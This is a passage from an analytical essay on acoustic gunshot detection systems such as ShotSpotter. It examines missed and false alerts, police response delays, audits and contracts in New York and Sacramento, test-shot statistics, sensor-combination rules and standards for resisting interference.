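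Davis et al. found a 322% increase in gunshot-related "calls for service" in Detroit. This probably doesn't contradict the drop, because police count an alert as a call for service, whereas Wong and Ramjee's team counted calls from residents. The total can therefore rise sharply even if residents call less.

If the drop in reporting was real, each miss did more harm while the drop lasted. A 47% drop would raise the share of misses that nobody reports from 75% to 87% if residents normally reported a quarter of all gunfire, because they would then report only 13%. For shootings with a victim, the same drop would be far worse, reducing q from 94% to 50% and raising the average delay in the earlier example from about five and a half minutes to 31. That is probably too pessimistic, since people who see someone bleeding are unlikely to rely on a microphone. The published figures do not separate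 calls about victims from other calls, and Ramjee told Michigan Public that better data on victims and ambulance times could have made the study more conclusive.

Detroit's own figures on unreported gunfire conflict. According to the 2022 leaflet, 711 of 7,503 alerts (9.5%) had a 911 call. In *Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy*, Bettison (2026) writes that 24.5% of alerts in 2025 had no call, so about three-quarters did. Residents may have started calling much more often, but the police may also have changed how they match calls to alerts. Accepting calls from a wider area or a longer period would produce more matches, and Bettison does not explain the method. About nine in ten misses would go unreported by the first figure, and about one in four by the second.

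Bettison also objects that the study covers the period before the full rollout in 2023 and says the department now uses the system much more effectively. Wong confirms that the data stop before the expansion, so the study can't settle whether Detroit's alerts help today, but this limitation isn't evidence that they do.

### When silence counts as evidence

A miss can do harm long after the shooting if people take the missing alert as proof that nobody fired. Imagine a trial in which a witness reports a shot at midnight, the network has no record of one, and the defence argues that the witness must be wrong. How much the silence should count depends on the system's recall, R. If false alarms are rare at any given moment, then

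odds of a shot after silence = odds before × (1 − R)

Suppose the witness's account alone puts the probability of a shot at 50%. If the network detects 97% of gunfire, as SoundThinking and the Chicago police have said, the lack of an alert lowers that probability to 3%. If it detects 70%, the rate reporters found for outdoor shootings with a victim in Chicago, the probability falls only to 23%. A jury that heard the first figure would give the missing alert far too much weight.

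If someone may have interfered with the sound, the lack of an alert is even weaker evidence that no shot was fired. Suppose the interference would hide 80% of the shots that the network would otherwise detect. If the network normally detects 70% of shots, it would then detect only 14%, and the lack of an alert would reduce the probability that a shot was fired from 50% to 46%. The missing alert would be almost worthless as evidence, but a court that did not know about the interference would still rely on it.

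After a miss, a court may have no recording, because the sensors keep audio for only 30 hours. An officer who answers a 911 call and sees no matching alert might also search less thoroughly and record the call as unfounded. The police file would then seem to confirm that the system was right not to send an alert.

Missing alerts can distort statistics too. Researchers have used ShotSpotter data to measure gunfire because alerts don't depend on residents' willingness to call. Detroit's leaflet likewise presents the 43% fall in recorded shots as a sign of changed behaviour. But the number of alerts also falls when the network misses more shots. A few induced misses would barely change a city's annual total, but if they all happened on one block, they could make it seem quiet and lead police to patrol it less.

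Indoors, an induced miss mainly causes delay. If an alert would have locked the doors after five seconds and a staff member locks them after 40, the miss has delayed the lockdown by 35 seconds. People in a building usually hear a shot, so a complete failure to respond is less likely than on an empty street at night, but the delay may give a gunman time to enter the next room. Its length depends heavily on whether staff would start the lockdown themselves or wait for a system they believe is automatic.

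### When officers go where nothing happened

An induced false alarm harms different people than an induced miss does. People near the reported position meet armed officers looking for a gunman, and people elsewhere have to wait for the police.

*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) gives the best estimate of the second cost. It covers Priority 1 911 calls in Chicago from 2016 to 2022, which concern immediate danger to life or serious damage to property. Twelve of the city's 22 police districts received ShotSpotter at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, so the study could compare districts that had just received it with districts that had not.

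| Outcome for Priority 1 calls | Change after ShotSpotter arrived |
|---|---|
| Time until dispatch | About 1 minute longer (23%) |
| Time until an officer arrives | About 2 minutes longer (13%) |
| Probability of an arrest | 9% lower |

Chicago gave alerts the same priority as these calls, so both needed the same officers. The delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, which supports the explanation that alerts kept officers busy. Police dispatches to medical emergencies also took nearly a minute longer, and ambulance crews may have to wait for police if a scene is dangerous.

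The study by Topper and Ferrazares (2026), published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in July, has some weaknesses. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls, and Chicago opened new police data centres at about the same time as it installed the sensors. Topper and Ferrazares examined both problems and kept their conclusions.

Real and false alerts both contribute to these delays, but a false alarm takes officers' time without any chance of helping a victim. Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. In the later part of the period, an average of 3.35 officers went to each alert and spent about 20 minutes at the scene. At that rate, one false alarm would take roughly 67 minutes of officers' time, and ten in a night would take about 11 hours.

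If alerts slowed the police down, switching them off should have made the police faster. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that response times for Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunshots improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that lost their sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that this is only a before-and-after comparison. The objection is fair, because the improvement is about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attribute to ShotSpotter, so something else probably contributed.

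The danger to people near a false alarm is harder to measure. A critic of the system told WDET's *Tracked and Traced* that it sends police "running into neighborhoods of color, often on high alert". Cities usually install sensors in areas with a lot of gun violence, so the residents who go without help after a miss are the same ones officers stop after a false alarm.

It is hard to say which error is worse. A wounded person could die if a shooting goes unreported, which outweighs a few hours of police time lost to a false alarm. But a false alarm can also end in a death if an officer mistakes a resident for the gunman. Repeated false alarms also delay the response to other emergency calls and may lead officers to take alerts less seriously. Officers could then respond slowly to a real shooting even though the detector worked.

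### Do small average benefits mean small costs?

Critics infer from these studies that a miss usually does little harm. If alerts do not reduce shootings, help police solve more cases or improve survival, losing one should not change much. The University of Michigan's briefing calls ShotSpotter "a redundant system". If that is right, an attacker who defeats it gains almost nothing.

Supporters point to people whom officers found through an alert. In October 2024, a bullet grazed a nine-year-old girl at home in Detroit, and the alert reached police before a 911 call, according to SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit’s Gunshot Detection Debate*. Since somebody did call, a miss would have delayed police by the time between the alert and the call. Shaw (2026), in *Sparks City Council Renews SoundThinking Inc. Contract*, reports that the police chief in Sparks, Nevada, told the city council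 that the system "helps us get to victims sooner". A resident objected that the chief's presentation had left out false alarms.

After Chicago switched off its sensors, the news site CWB Chicago began listing people who had been shot where nobody called 911 or callers gave a wrong or vague location. By August 2025 it had counted 54, according to WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025). Vargas, who carried out the Chicago crime analysis, called this an invalid way to judge the effect of removing ShotSpotter. CWB's managing partner correctly replied that crime levels and emergency response are different questions. But the list can't show how many of the 54 shootings ShotSpotter would have detected. If it had detected 70%, police would have received about 38 more alerts. It is unknown how many of those victims were worse off because help came later.

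The two readings are compatible, because studies of this size can easily fail to detect a benefit that only a few people receive. Suppose an alert is the only warning for 6% of wounded people, and half of them would die without it. Losing every alert would then raise the death rate from, say, 15% to 18%. A study would need about 2,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but Hartford's had 89 and 68.

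## How can misses be found and made rarer?

Operators can find more misses by comparing alerts with records that don't depend on the network, by firing test shots and by monitoring the sensors. Adding a second kind of sensor reduces misses, but only if either kind can trigger an alert by itself. Nearly all the evidence for these measures concerns ordinary errors, and no public standard for gunshot detectors appears to require a test against deliberate interference.

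### Comparing alerts with other records

A search for misses has to start from a list of shootings, because a missed shooting produces no alert. Each morning a police analyst could list the previous day's confirmed outdoor shootings in the covered area and look for an alert that matches each one in time and place. Any shooting without a match is a possible miss. The analyst can't wait long, because ShotSpotter's sensors keep audio for only 30 hours.

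| Source of known shootings | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 911 calls | Gunfire that residents noticed | Unreported gunfire, and often the exact place |
| Hospital admissions | Wounded people, even if nobody called | Gunfire that hurt nobody, and often the place |
| Recovered casings | Physical proof and a precise position | Guns that leave no casings, and places nobody searched |

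The analyst then needs to know at which stage the system missed the shot. City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), a five-year contract with SoundThinking, gives police access to incidents that reviewers thought unlikely to be gunfire, along with the audio and any change of label. If the missing shot is among them, the sensors picked it up and a person or the software rejected it later. If it isn't, the police can ask the company to search the stored audio.

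Matching a call to an alert takes judgement. Piza et al. cite research in which the reported address of a shooting was on average 60 to 90 feet (18 to 27 metres) from the location the detector gave. A strict matching rule would count some detected shootings as misses, while a loose one would pair missed shootings with unrelated alerts. Publishing the results under both rules would show how much they depend on the choice of rule.

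Some shootings appear in no record at all. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) compared police notifications inside and outside three ShotSpotter zones in Fayetteville, North Carolina, over 18 months before and 18 months after the system arrived. That design can show whether the sensors bring police more reports, but not how much gunfire both the sensors and the residents missed. Wildlife biologists face the same problem when they count animals, and estimate the unseen ones from the overlap between two counts:

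missed by both = (alert only × call only) / both

In Durham's pilot, 26% of confirmed gunshots had only an alert, 40% had only a call and 34% had both. From these figures, the formula gives about 31 unreported shootings for every 100 known ones, and a recall of 46% for the network. The formula assumes that alerts and calls are independent, but they probably aren't, because a long burst of gunfire is more likely to produce both. The true recall may therefore be lower.

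Contracts often rely on a much weaker check. In Sacramento, a miss counts only if the city reports it to SoundThinking with credible evidence. Only 607 of the city's 4,136 alerts from 2020 to 2024 (15%) had a matching call from a resident. If police also learned of only 15% of misses, a network that detected 60% of gunfire would seem to detect 91% and pass the contract's 90% standard. The 15% is probably too low for real gunfire, since some of the alerts must have been false. The New York City Comptroller found a far higher share for June 2023, when 89 of 122 confirmed shootings with an alert (73%) also had a 911 call. But that figure is pushed up because a 911 call is one of the ways New York confirms a shooting.

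Operators should also check the sounds that the software dismisses. If independent listeners found no gunfire in a random sample of 3,000, operators could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all dismissed sounds were gunfire. At ten seconds per recording, the listening would take about eight hours. The listeners would still miss any shot that noise had completely masked.

### How many test shots are enough?

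Test shots avoid the problem of unreported gunfire. Suppose a city wants to know whether its network detects 90% of shots or only 80%. If the network misses each shot independently with probability m, the chance of at most k misses in n shots is

P = Σ C(n, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i shots it misses. The table sets the pass mark roughly halfway between the two rates.

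| Test shots | Pass mark | Chance that a 90% network fails | Chance that an 80% network passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 1 miss | 26% | 38% |
| 30 | At most 4 misses | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | At most 14 misses | 7% | 8% |
| 200 | At most 29 misses | 2% | 3% |

About 100 shots are enough to keep the risk of passing an inadequate network and the risk of failing an adequate one both below one in ten. Sacramento's contract calls a sample "Statistically Significant" once it contains 30 incidents over at least 30 days, for an area of up to three square miles. With 30 incidents and a strict 90% pass mark, a network that detects 80% of incidents would pass 12% of the time, and one that detects 90% would fail 35% of the time.

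These figures assume that each shot is a separate trial, but shots fired from the same spot tend to succeed or fail together. If r measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1, and the testers fire s shots at each place, then

effective number of shots = n / (1 + (s − 1) · r)

At r = 0.1, the 324 rounds that police fired at nine places in Pittsburgh provide as much information about the whole area as 72 independent shots would. A city with a limited budget should therefore test at more places before it fires more rounds at each one.

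Calhoun explains in *ShotSpotter Sample Live Fire Test Data* that the company uses live fire to check that it has installed enough sensors for the community. These tests would be more useful if they were repeated after a software update or a change of sensors. The reviewers on duty shouldn't know about the test, or they may listen more carefully than usual. Police already know when officers fire their own guns, so those shootings provide a few extra trials at no cost. One example is the Rochester shooting that the system labelled as a helicopter.

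Indoor detectors need tests in furnished rooms. US Navy engineers tested one in an office at a base in Charleston, where cubicles absorb sound. Naval Technology reports that they varied the sensor mounts, the weapons and the firing points to measure the probability of detection. The trade publication SecurityInformed points out that a shooting range is a poor substitute, because most detectors will report a shot there. It recommends asking what happens when fire alarms and strobe lights are also going off.

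### Faults that look like silence

A sensor that reports nothing may be on a quiet street, or its microphone may have failed. A regular status message shows that the sensor's computer and data link work, but not whether its microphone does. Testing the microphone requires a self-test with a known signal. Software can also compare each sensor's background noise level with its past levels and with those of neighbouring sensors. If five sensors register a clap of thunder and a sixth does not, the sixth probably has a fault.

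Noise can prevent a working sensor from detecting gunfire. If noise from new building work halves the distance at which sensors can pick up a shot, each covers a quarter of its former area, and a street that had 12 sensors in range has about three. If each sensor in range has a 60% chance of registering a shot and the network needs three to locate it, the chance of an alert falls from nearly 100% to 22%.

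The network should report such a loss as a fault. Dispatchers would then know that the lack of an alert from that street means little, and they could give more weight to a single 911 call. A log of noise levels would also help investigators after a miss. A sudden rise near the time and place of a shooting deserves a closer look, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose.

Under Sacramento's contract, if SoundThinking identifies a fault that affects its ability to meet the detection standard, it must tell the city what happened, how the fault affects the service and when it expects a repair. But the company decides which faults are serious enough to report. In Chicago, executives wrote privately that they couldn't admit to the city that sensors were out of service. With an automatic feed of sensor status, customers would learn of outages without relying on the company to report them.

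Indoor systems may get less attention. A sales executive at Shooter Detection Systems told SDM, a magazine for security installers, that indoor gunshot detectors need an inspection at least once a year, as fire alarms do. If inspections were annual and a detector had no self-test, a fault would go unnoticed for six months on average.

### Either sensor or both?

Adding a flash sensor or a camera can reduce misses or increase them, depending on the rule that combines the signals. If sound detects a share a of gunshots and flash detects a share b, and the two are independent, then

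recall if either is enough = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

recall if both are necessary = a · b

The figures in the table are invented. The sound classifier normally detects 90% of shots, the flash detector 80% and the video detector 70%. Out of 1,000 bangs that are not shots, they give false alarms for 50, 10 and 20 respectively. In the third column, noise or deliberate interference has reduced the sound classifier's detection rate to 30%.

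| Rule | Normal recall | Recall with sound impaired | False alarms per 1,000 other bangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 90% | 30% | 50 |
| Sound or flash | 98% | 86% | About 60 |
| Sound and flash | 72% | 24% | Fewer than 1 |
| Any two of sound, flash and video | 90% | 67% | About 2 |

Requiring both signals makes an induced miss easier, because an attacker has to defeat only one sensor instead of the two they would have to defeat if either signal were enough. Accepting any two of three signals keeps both misses and false alarms low in this example, but it requires a third sensor.

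Real sensors are less independent than the formulas assume. A wall that hides the flash may also muffle the sound. If 10% of shots can't be picked up by any sensor, no rule for combining the sensors can detect more than 90%.

Shooter Detection Systems developed a portable outdoor detector with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to HSToday's *DHS S&T Develops Portable Outdoor Gunshot Detection Technology for Law Enforcement*, it uses sound and flash "to detect and validate each gunshot", which drastically reduces false positives. The detector seems to require both signals, so buyers should ask how many real shots it rejects. Engadget's *The Department of Homeland Security says it developed a portable gunshot detection system* notes that DHS gave no details of its accuracy when announcing it.

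The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. A building could lock its doors automatically when both sensors trigger, and have a guard check the cameras when only one does. Similarly, ShotSpotter's reviewers in Sacramento send police a "probable gunfire" alert when they can't tell whether a sound is gunfire, instead of rejecting it. Doing this consistently should prevent some misses, though it will also send officers to more false alarms caused by fireworks.

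### Keeping 911 calls independent

Residents are also a kind of second sensor, and changing the sound so that a classifier makes a mistake needn't stop them from recognising a gunshot. If the network detects a share R of shootings and someone calls about a share q, the share that nobody reports is

(1 − R)(1 − q)

If people call about 94% of shootings with a victim and the sensors detect 70%, only 1.8% go unreported. If interference cut detection to 14%, the unreported share would still be only about 5%, unless the attacker chose a place with few witnesses. But if detection fell to 14% and residents, having become used to the sensors, called about only half of the shootings, 43% would go unreported.

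A city that installs sensors should therefore keep asking residents to call. Dispatchers shouldn't lower the priority of a call because there was no alert, especially when nearby sensors are faulty. The city should also record calls and alerts separately. If a dispatcher merges them into one incident and keeps only the alert, nobody can later use the calls to estimate what the network missed.

### What New York's auditors asked for

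The New York City Comptroller's audit contrasted the contract's high performance rates with the small share of alerts that police confirmed, and made five recommendations. The Comptroller's one-page summary, *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), includes the police department's answers.

| Recommendation | NYPD's answer |
|---|---|
| Don't renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation | Disagreed |
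| Develop standards that take unconfirmed alerts into account | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
| Publish data on alerts, misses, staff time and response times | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
| Follow up where performance falls below 90% | Agreed |
| Pay invoices within 30 days | Agreed |

The Comptroller's press release, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, instead counts three recommendations as rejected. That is harsher than the audit, though an agency that neither agrees nor disagrees with a recommendation has not committed to carrying it out.

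The NYPD replied that it was open to suggestions on standards but had "not received a recommended standard". The complaint is reasonable, because the auditors restated the problem in their reply without proposing a formula. A better standard could include separate recall figures for shootings with a victim and for test shots, and divide alerts into confirmed, unfounded and unknown. SoundThinking would have little reason to object to those three categories, since it argues that an unconfirmed alert may be real.

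The NYPD said that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret them if they were published, and that it would have to check whether publishing them was feasible and legal. The auditors answered that nothing on their list was inherently confidential. Some of the information took them considerable work to produce. They had to combine two databases to estimate that, in June 2023, officers reached alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor shots and spent 427 hours on alerts they couldn't confirm. The NYPD objects that the first figure ignores the time residents take to call. SoundThinking rejects most of the audit but supports its call for better record-keeping and more transparency.

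The penalties in New York's contract with SoundThinking give the company only a weak reason to prevent misses. It paid $90,756 in penalties for the nine quarters from April 2022 to June 2024, about 0.5% of its fees for that period. The maximum penalty is about $1.13 million a year, roughly 15% of the annual fee.

Sacramento's terms are even weaker. The contract sets standards for detection, speed of review and availability of the service, and the city gets a free week, worth about $10,000, for each quarter in which the company fails two or more of them. On a plain reading, the company owes nothing if it fails only the detection standard. But Sacramento's contract counts an alert in the wrong place as an error, which New York's formula does not.

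In February 2025 the Comptroller declined to register the renewal of New York's contract. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives procedural reasons. The renewal added an option for a fourth year, which the city's rules did not allow, and the NYPD had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. The office can review only procedure at this stage and stated that the audit "was not a factor".

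Lander still complained that the contract gave the company no incentive to reduce false positives. SoundThinking replied that the NYPD had asked for the extra year and that the contract contains performance standards and penalties. Both can be right, because the penalties depend on misses and not on false alarms. On 18 February, 13 days after the refusal, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

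New York could probably have demanded more from SoundThinking. The city supplied 29% of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*, and few suppliers can afford to lose a customer that large.

### Does any standard test for deliberate interference?

*Detection Systems*, a catalogue from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, lists an indoor gunshot detector tested to a British government standard, "Gunshot Detection Systems V1.0 2018". The maker announced in *Guardian Gunshot Detection System Achieves Approval by UK Government Authority* (2018) that it had achieved a 100% detection rate and no false alerts in the trials. A perfect score is hard to interpret without the number of shots, because a detector that reports all of 30 test shots could still plausibly have a true miss rate of almost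 10%. The catalogue doesn't describe the standard's tests, so they may or may not include deliberate interference.

A DHS laboratory assessed the portable sound-and-flash detector at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and published *Gunshot detection system* (2023). Six police officers from three states set up the sensors, watched the notifications on a computer and a phone, and discussed the system with laboratory staff, according to IFCPP, an organisation for the protection of cultural property. This kind of exercise is good for learning whether officers can use a detector, but it gives little indication of how well the detector resists an attack.

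Standards for burglar alarms address tampering more thoroughly. The European standard for indoor glass-break detectors, *EN 50131-2-7-1:2012* (2012), has requirements for self-tests and for detecting removal from the wall and masking, which in alarm systems normally means covering or blocking a sensor. It also includes a test with broadband noise, but only to check that the noise doesn't cause a false alarm. A detector could pass that test and still miss a breaking window in the same noise. An older American standard, NILECJ's *Sound Sensing Units for Intrusion Alarm Systems*, also includes tests of tamper resistance.

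None of these requirements clearly covers sound designed to mislead a classifier. A gunshot standard could start from them and add a test of whether the detector still reports real shots despite noise and interference.

### Secrecy, testing and privacy

Vendors have a serious argument for keeping their classifiers secret. The tiny changes that Subramanian and colleagues designed to fool one network rarely worked on another, so publishing a commercial model could make it easier to attack. Keeping sensor locations secret also protects the people who host the sensors. SoundThinking withholds exact positions even from the police in New York and Sacramento.

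A secret classifier may still have weaknesses, and customers can't tell how serious they are. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) argue that marketing material and customers' error reports can't replace rigorous testing. They want gunshot detection to follow IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking critical software such as that in medical devices. In 2024, Minneapolis' council asked its staff for ways to evaluate ShotSpotter, including the use of outside contractors, according to the city's *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems*.

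An independent laboratory could test a supplier's current software under a confidentiality agreement, so the model wouldn't have to be made public. The tests would use recordings and live shots that the supplier hadn't seen in advance. The laboratory could publish the software's recall in quiet conditions, in ordinary noise and under interference, but give details of any successful attack only to the supplier. Each condition would need about 100 independent shots, and the laboratory would have to repeat the tests after major updates. This would be expensive for one city, so a federal agency or a group of customers would be a more realistic sponsor.

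Adding sensors also increases surveillance. Cameras record people who have nothing to do with a shooting, while an infrared sensor that reports only flashes reveals much less. Microphones can pick up speech. In 2019 New York University's Policing Project reviewed ShotSpotter's privacy safeguards at the company's request. The New York audit quotes the project's conclusion that the risks were "relatively limited", although someone could conceivably use the sensors for deliberate voice surveillance. The company says it adopted the project's recommendations, which included storing less audio and resisting requests for it.

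Storing less audio protects privacy but makes misses harder to investigate. Operators could avoid part of this conflict by keeping noise levels and the times of loud pulses for months, since these contain no speech, and saving audio only around a reported shooting. Sacramento's contract limits the recordings police receive to the gunfire and one second on either side. That is enough for a shot the system has found, but an analyst looking for a missed one may need several minutes of audio from several sensors. The city must therefore rely on SoundThinking to search for the company's own mistakes, unless both agree to let an independent auditor hear the audio.
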